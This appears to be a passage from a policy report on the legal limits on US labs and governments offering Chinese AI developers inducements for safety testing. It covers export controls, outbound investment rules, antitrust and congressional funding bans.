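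American export law can apply to British or Japanese companies too, because it still covers an item after it leaves the United States. If a lab in London receives controlled technology from California and passes it on to Beijing, the transfer is a reexport under the EAR, and the lab needs the same permission as an American exporter. The EAR can also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%.

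US export controls reach even further for chips, because the foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS kept that rule in November. Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and installed in a French data centre are therefore subject to the EAR, even if they never passed through the United States. If the data centre's French operator starts renting Alibaba more computing power than the threshold allows, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved.

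Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule does not ban American chips in allied countries' data centres, but that the data centres must check their customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that can ship without a licence must still warn the buyer that the buyer will need one if it later provides too much computing power to Chinese companies.

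Opening a subsidiary in an allied country doesn't help a Chinese developer obtain chips either. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance dated 31 May that they need a licence to export chips to companies whose ultimate parent is in China. An Alibaba office in Singapore is therefore subject to the same licence requirement as the company's headquarters in Hangzhou.

The US government can also punish a foreign company that the EAR doesn't bind directly. In May 2025 BIS warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List if it trained a model for a Chinese firm and the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. For a European lab that depends on Nvidia chips, this threat may matter more than the details of the regulations.

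Allied companies have more freedom to share safety knowledge. The EAR generally doesn't cover a testing method that British researchers develop in Britain without controlled American technology, so American export law generally doesn't stop them from sharing it with Zhipu, though they still have to follow British law. A Western lab could therefore work privately with Zhipu more easily from London than from San Francisco, unless it relied on its American colleagues for the method.

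### Investing in a Chinese developer

A company could offer to invest in a Chinese developer that agrees to stricter safety testing. The developer's presence on the Entity List alone wouldn't prevent this, since the list restricts goods, software and technology rather than money. Since January 2025, separate Treasury rules (31 CFR Part 850) have governed American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology.

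Whether Treasury bars an investment in an AI company depends partly on how much computing power the company used for its models:

| Training computation of the largest model | Effect on an American investor |
|---|---|
| Over 10²³ operations | Must notify Treasury |
| Over 10²⁵ operations | May not invest |

The threshold for a ban drops to 10²⁴ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Treasury bars investment in companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, whatever the size of the model. It also bars stakes in AI developers, such as Zhipu, that are on the Entity List and do any of the work the rules cover.

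Researchers often estimate the number of operations by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens it learned from, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Judging by V3 alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek after notifying Treasury. The largest Chinese models have since taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the threshold for a ban on investment. Most investments in a Chinese frontier developer are therefore now illegal unless Treasury grants a national-interest exemption.

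The rules generally allow Americans to buy publicly traded shares, such as Zhipu's in Hong Kong. This is of little use as an inducement, because an ordinary buyer pays another shareholder rather than the company, and the exception doesn't cover purchases that bring special rights, such as a board seat. The rules also cover joint ventures, so labs should check them before setting up a shared research company. They usually don't cover an ordinary research contract that gives the American side no ownership.

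In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered, and extends the programme beyond China to several other countries, including Russia and Iran. Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. Until those take effect, investors must follow Part 850.

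### Agreements between rival labs

An inducement would be stronger if all the leading labs offered it on the same terms. If Anthropic refused Moonshot access until Moonshot published its safety tests, but OpenAI set no such condition, Moonshot could go to OpenAI. The two labs could agree on a common condition, but American antitrust law makes this risky.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint refusal to sell to someone is a group boycott, and courts are especially suspicious when the target competes with the companies that organise it, as Moonshot does. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a boycott isn't automatically illegal. Courts are more likely to condemn it without a detailed inquiry if the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Otherwise they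 usually weigh its harm to competition against its benefits.

Safety is a weaker defence than the labs might hope. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. Labs would have a stronger argument if they could show that a shared condition made the market work better, for example by giving customers test results they could compare.

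A lab that decides alone has much more freedom. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a company may generally choose its own customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to serve Chinese companies, which is lawful as long as each made its own decision. Both could also announce safety conditions for access, but they could violate antitrust law if they first discussed the conditions and promised each other to keep to them.

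The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 might protect the labs, since the customers would be in China. It exempts export business from the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce in the United States, or harms another American exporter. A boycott that only hurt Moonshot's business in China might therefore be exempt. But Moonshot also sells to American customers, who would have less choice if it were weakened.

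Joint offers raise similar problems if the labs agree on prices or discounts. Developing something together and letting everyone use it is much safer. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts cannot treat many joint research and standard-setting projects as automatically illegal. If the participants notify the government, the Act also limits a successful plaintiff's recovery to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The labs could write a common safety test under this law, and each would then decide separately whether to reward Chinese developers that pass it.

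Labs may also jointly ask Congress or BIS to require safety tests as a condition for access. Antitrust law generally allows this, even if the resulting rule hurts a competitor. If BIS imposes the condition, the labs no longer need an agreement among themselves.

### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five things an American lab might do in December 2026. "Open" means the lab normally needs no permission. The answers assume the recipient has no link to military intelligence. They are a general guide, not legal advice, because small changes in the facts can change the result.

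| Case | Unlisted Chinese developer | Zhipu | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety paper | Open | Open | Published information is not subject to the EAR (15 CFR 734.7) |
| Privately advising on testing | Open, if the methods are not on the control list | Needing a licence, if the advice includes unpublished technology | Zhipu's listing covers everything subject to the EAR (15 CFR 744.11) |
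| Giving API access for safety tests | Unsettled | Unsettled | BIS's older opinions say remote use is no export, but its June 2026 order treated it as one |
| Hosting a researcher | Open, if the researcher sees no controlled technology | Needing a licence, if the researcher sees unpublished technology | Showing someone technology can be an export (15 CFR 734.13 and 734.15) |
| Investing | Barred, if a model used more than 10²⁵ operations | Barred | Treasury's outbound investment rules (31 CFR Part 850) |

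Publishing is the simplest case, and it makes direct discussions easier too. If the lab puts its testing protocol online first, it can walk Zhipu's engineers through it without a licence. Questions about why a test fails on Zhipu's own model are harder. An answer that draws on the lab's unpublished experience may contain technology subject to the EAR, so the lab should have someone in the meeting who knows which questions not to answer.

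The purpose of API access makes no legal difference. A Chinese developer that uses Claude to check its own model's answers is using Claude remotely, just like a developer that wants to copy Claude. A lab could ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence beforehand. It could also run the tests itself and send back only the results, but it would need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished results if they amounted to technology subject to the EAR.

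Hosting a researcher takes more preparation than the table shows. For several common work visas, the sponsoring lab has to certify to the immigration authorities whether it needs an export licence for the technology the researcher will see. A visitor who remains on Zhipu's payroll is the hardest case, because whatever she learns may go back to a listed company. The lab could give her a separate office, access only to published work and no account on its internal systems. It could also share uncontrolled methods with a researcher from an unlisted developer, and make the next visit conditional on that developer publishing its tests.

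## What governments may offer and how Congress responds

An administration can offer a Chinese developer some inducements without Congress's approval, but Congress decides how much of that freedom the administration keeps. Congress writes the export laws and can bar agencies from spending money on dealings with China.

### What an administration can do alone

The president can open talks with Beijing without asking Congress, as Trump did in May 2026. His Commerce Department can grant, refuse or attach conditions to export licences within the limits of the law. The H200 licences already carried conditions, so a requirement to publish safety tests would be a new use of an existing practice.

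An administration can also spare a company from a sanction, as Trump's did by delaying DeepSeek's addition to the Entity List. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, along with those of the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The administration delayed them all to avoid friction with Beijing. Nobody has reported that it asked DeepSeek for anything in return, so the delay was a concession. If officials told DeepSeek that it would stay off the list only while it published its safety tests, they would be threatening a sanction.

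Delaying a listing is easier than undoing one. Under BIS's rules, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. A single agency, such as the Pentagon, could therefore block Z.ai's removal unless the White House overruled it.

The executive can tighten controls just as freely. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed Commerce to issue its November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. A Chinese developer therefore has to consider that the department making it an offer may restrict it a month later.

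### The Wolf Amendment

The simplest way for Congress to stop an offer is to ban an agency from spending money on it. The best-known example is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. In October 2010 NASA's administrator visited China to explore cooperation in human spaceflight. Six months later Congress put Wolf's ban into a spending law, and it has renewed the ban ever since.

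The amendment forbids NASA to use its funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically allows it. NASA also can't host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. An activity is exempt if NASA consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the activity poses no risk of passing on technology or data that matters to national or economic security. NASA must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials directly involved in human rights violations. Because the ban covers only bilateral work, NASA can take part in multilateral projects that include China.

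Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) overstates the amendment's role when it says China built its own station because it could not join the international one. China had planned a station since 1992 and launched its first test module only five months after Congress passed the ban.

The amendment has made people unsure about what it allows. In 2013 a NASA centre turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets outside the solar system, then reversed its decision after Wolf pointed out that his amendment did not require it. Other researchers may not have been cautious enough. Payload's *NASA-Funded Research May Create Chinese Security Risk, Report Says* describes a House report which found that NASA had potentially supported hundreds of collaborations with Chinese researchers since 2015. Two senior Republicans, Grassley and Moolenaar,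 wrote to NASA to question a paper that acknowledged NASA funding and listed only Stanford and Chinese co-authors. They also asked the FBI how many waiver requests it had received since fiscal 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding ‘bilateral collaboration’ with CCP*.

Payload adds that the ban also covers the White House science office. Its head, Michael Kratsios, speaks for the administration on the AI dialogue with China. The office defied the ban in 2011 by joining official talks with Chinese counterparts. The Justice Department defended the office, arguing that Congress cannot use its control of spending to stop the president from conducting diplomacy. Congress's auditors disagreed and found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. A similar ban on AI talks would therefore face a serious constitutional objection,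 but a ban on joint research would be much easier to defend.

Congress has already begun to apply the model beyond space. Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (2026) reports that a spending bill passed by the House in January 2026 barred the National Science Foundation (NSF), as well as NASA, from bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress explicitly authorised it. The bill also required the Commerce Department, NASA and the NSF to tell Congress every quarter about their employees' trips to China. Trump signed it on 23 January, according to Kiraly and Koeppel (2026), in *NASA is funded. Now what?*

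CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, so Congress would learn of any trip its staff made to Shanghai. But the ban on cooperation, as the *Liberty Times* describes it, covers only NASA and the NSF, so CAISI could still exchange testing methods with a Chinese laboratory, subject to the export rules. Congress could prevent that by adding CAISI to the ban in the next spending law.

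### Conditions on research money

The Pentagon keeps a list, called the 1286 list after the section of the law that created it, of foreign institutions that it considers a danger to American research. It includes 130 institutions, most of them Chinese, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit* (2026), and in July 2026 the Pentagon added prominent civilian universities. Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that an American university does with a listed institution or anyone who works there. An official can waive the ban only in the interest of national security.

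This restricts some work that export law allows. For example, a university group with a Pentagon grant might want to study deception in language models with colleagues at a listed Chinese university and publish everything. The results would probably fall outside the export rules, but the group could not use its grant for the project.

In August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to a Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* (2026). Some of these were precautionary and involved institutions that were not on the list. The NSF had already banned projects with restricted institutions in July, after previously approving them case by case, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese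 institutions*.

The list may soon cover more of China's AI researchers. In October John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities and 62 laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. The universities include Tsinghua, whose researchers founded Z.ai.

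These conditions apply to federal money. A company that pays for its own safety research could still work with Tsinghua, as long as it followed the export rules. If the Pentagon agrees to Moolenaar's request, a private lab will have more freedom to cooperate than a professor with a Pentagon grant.

### The science agreement

The United States and China signed their first science and technology agreement in 1979. In June 2023 ten House Republicans, led by Moolenaar's predecessor Mike Gallagher, asked the State Department to let it lapse. The department negotiated a narrower version instead, and the two governments signed it in December 2024 for another five years.

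The State Department says the new version covers only basic research and does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies. The White House's 2024 list of such technologies includes AI and methods for improving AI safety, so research meant purely to make models safer falls in the same category as research that makes them more capable.

The agreement therefore gives American agencies no framework for AI safety research with China, but it doesn't forbid separate arrangements such as the AI dialogue announced in September 2026.

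### Government purchases

An administration that wanted to offer a Chinese developer market access would find it difficult to include sales to the federal government. In early 2025 several agencies, including the Navy and NASA, told staff not to use DeepSeek. The annual defence act that Trump signed that December required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. The January 2026 spending law also required the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA and the NSF to check for Chinese involvement before buying information technology, according to the *Liberty Times*.

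The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would go further. A federal council would list AI systems from China and other foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use those systems without an exemption, such as one for research or testing. CAISI would need such an exemption to keep evaluating Chinese models.

### What allied governments can offer

Britain, South Korea and other allies can hold exchanges without meeting Congress's conditions on American research money. They can also give recognition when an American president would find it awkward to do so.

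In November 2023 Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, over the objections of some Conservatives, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. China sent a vice-minister of science and signed a joint declaration on AI risks with the United States and more than twenty other countries. Six months later, Zhipu signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea. As far as is publicly known, the hosts did not make Zhipu's invitation conditional on signing.

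Washington could have invited the same people. The practical advantage of an allied host is that American officials can take part without making a bilateral offer to China. If London organised a joint test of a new model with CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab, for example, even a ban worded like the Wolf Amendment would probably leave room for CAISI to join. (No one has announced such a test.)

Allies have much less freedom with hardware. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would direct American officials to negotiate with key allies and then apply US controls to those allies' companies, according to Eastland. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

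### How Congress has reacted

Backlash here means Congress responds to an offer by making it, or later offers, harder to carry out. The mildest forms are letters and hearings, which take up officials' time and may scare off a cautious university. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents. A bill changes the law only if it passes, so its sponsors often try to attach it to one that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence act. A ban inside a spending law, such as the Wolf Amendment, is called a budget rider.

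After the May 2026 summit, Semafor asked three senators about the planned AI dialogue with China. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it because he wanted some form of international agreement. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was "very wary" and expected China to use the channel to steal intellectual property. The disagreement didn't follow party lines, and none proposed stopping the talks.

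In September, 29 House Democrats urged more AI diplomacy with China. Their letter, summarised in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), called for common red lines, a crisis channel, efforts to keep advanced AI from third parties, and dialogue between American and Chinese safety researchers. It did not propose offering China chips or loosening export controls. A week later the two governments announced their incident-reporting channel, but Bessent had probably begun preparing it before the letter.

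**Chips.** Members reacted much more strongly to the H200 sales. In January, a month after Trump announced the sales, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which originally gave Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In November the committee's Republican chairman published the licensing records, and in December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls.

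By then a scandal was driving the reaction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang resigned on 12 November over the scandal, which involved a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. The episode clearly helped the chip bills, but it can't explain a 42–2 vote ten months earlier.

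Moolenaar's committee favours strict limits on chips and computing power. When Commerce restricted remote access in November, he said America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

No administration is known to have offered Beijing one of the best closed American models, so Congress has had no such offer to oppose. It has responded to Chinese models by restricting their use in government.

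The Select Committee wants enforcement and new law on research with China. After reviewing NASA's record, it recommended that NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department form a joint task force to investigate possible breaches of the Wolf Amendment, according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026). But proposals to restrict research with China don't always pass. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to add the SAFE Research Act to the defence bill. The act would have stopped every federal agency from funding researchers who collaborate with "hostile foreign entities", according to Agarwal's *House Passes FY26 NDAA* (2025). Universities objected that its definitions were far too broad. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025), and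 negotiators left the act out of the bill.

The table compares these reactions. Only the last column shows whether Congress changed the law.

| What was on offer | Main reaction in Congress | New law by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks | Mixed comments from senators, and a letter from 29 House Democrats in favour | None |
| Renewal of the science agreement | A letter from ten House Republicans against it | None, but the State Department narrowed the agreement |
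| H200 chips | Committee vote, release of licensing records, hearing | None yet, though three bills were close |
| Federally funded research with Chinese institutions | Investigations, letters and bills | Several funding bans |
| Space cooperation in 2010 | Budget rider | The Wolf Amendment |

Critics who predict that offers will provoke Congress have therefore been largely right about chips and research money. They have so far been wrong about AI talks, although even exploratory talks can be followed by a ban, as happened after the 2010 visit to China. None of these offers was strictly an inducement, because nobody asked a Chinese developer for a safety commitment in return. We don't know whether such a condition would make members of Congress more tolerant, or whether they would see the offer as rewarding China for a promise.

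There is also some evidence that Congress compensates when a president softens towards China. In December 2025, while the administration kept its language mild to protect a trade truce, Congress was adding limits on investment in China and on Chinese biotechnology to the defence act, as The Hill's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* (2025) reports. The act passed 312–112 in the House and 77–20 in the Senate, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

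### Bills pending in December 2026

Three chip bills were close to becoming law. On 3 December, according to Eastland, the last congressional leader whose approval they needed agreed to attach them to the defence act for fiscal 2027. Both chambers still had to pass that act, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but the White House can lobby for changes until the text is final. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips.

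| Bill | What it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, and remote access to advanced chips abroad | Cleared for the defence act |
| Chip Security Act | Exports of advanced chips without a way to track their location or inventory | Cleared for the defence act |
| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including by allied companies | Cleared for the defence act |
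| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled equipment, by giving Commerce clear power to require licences | Passed the House |
| SIRA Act | Federally funded research with organisations on US restricted lists | Introduced in May 2026, still not law in October |
| SAFE Research Act | Federal funding for researchers with ties to "hostile foreign entities" | Left out of the defence act in December 2025 |
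| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies' use of Chinese AI models | Introduced in June 2025, not among the bills Eastland lists for the defence act |

Eastland says the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as a permanent ban. Under either version, an administration could not offer a Chinese developer the most attractive chips, though it could apparently still offer the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. The original mechanism for blocking individual licences was limited, because Congress would have had to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

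The SIRA Act would do the most damage to scientific exchange. It would bar federally funded universities, national laboratories and private research organisations from joint projects, co-authored papers, data sharing and staff exchanges with organisations on the government's restricted lists, according to Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research*. An American professor can currently write a safety paper with Z.ai for open publication without an export licence. Under the bill, she would need a waiver to do so as part of federally funded work, and the government would have to notify Congress of the waiver.

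In October, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the bill, as The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* reports. Sponsors will have to reintroduce this bill, and any other in the table, if it isn't law when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Whether a failed offer leaves less room

A critic who thinks an offer is harmless may still oppose it because of what Congress might do if it goes wrong. The best precedent involves satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying an American-built satellite, and engineers from two American companies helped work out why. Officials concluded that the companies had given this help without the necessary licences. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also make Chinese missiles more reliable, and in 1998 they moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list, under the same export rules as fighter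 jets.

A former congressman who voted for that law now regrets its effects. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he recalls that foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of the US rules. He is arguing against the current chip bills, so he has reason to stress the damage. But the restrictions did last, since Congress did not let the president relax them for most countries until 2013 and kept them for China.

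The case closely resembles AI safety work, because finding out why a rocket failed makes it both safer and more useful. An American lab that helped a Chinese developer fix an unreliable model could face the same accusation.

A simple calculation shows when the risk of backlash should stop an offer. Suppose an offer succeeds with probability *q* and is then worth *V*. If it fails, Congress passes a ban with probability *r*, and the ban destroys future cooperation worth *F*. The offer is worth making only if:

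*qV* > (1 − *q*)*rF*

If the chance of success is one in four, *V* has to be more than 3*r* times *F*. For a published exchange of testing methods, *r* might be 5%, so the offer would have to be worth at least 15% of the cooperation it puts at risk. For chips, *r* might be 50%, and the offer would have to be worth one and a half times as much as all that cooperation. (These probabilities are guesses, and the formula optimistically assumes that Congress leaves a successful offer alone.)

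Supporters of exchange reply that narrow, open arrangements have survived even when Congress was hostile. The science agreement outlasted the campaign to end it. In 2023 NASA used the exception in the Wolf Amendment to let its researchers apply to study rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon. NASA told Congress first, the request covered one set of samples, and American scientists stood to benefit.

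These examples support narrow offers with clear limits more than they support offers in general. Each arrangement covered a limited subject, and officials could show what would and wouldn't reach China. The State Department preserved the science agreement partly by leaving AI out. A written exchange of testing procedures, disclosed to Congress in advance, would resemble the arrangements that survived, while private technical help for a company on the Entity List would be more like the satellite case.

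The new Congress will probably also treat safety talks with China differently from chip exports. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the three members who led the September letter are senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and its subcommittees. Two other signatories co-chair a new caucus on AI safety. But the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, supports adding chip restrictions to the defence act, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backs all three chip bills. An administration that wants to exchange safety methods with China may find more allies in Congress in 2027, but they are unlikely to support offering chips as an inducement.
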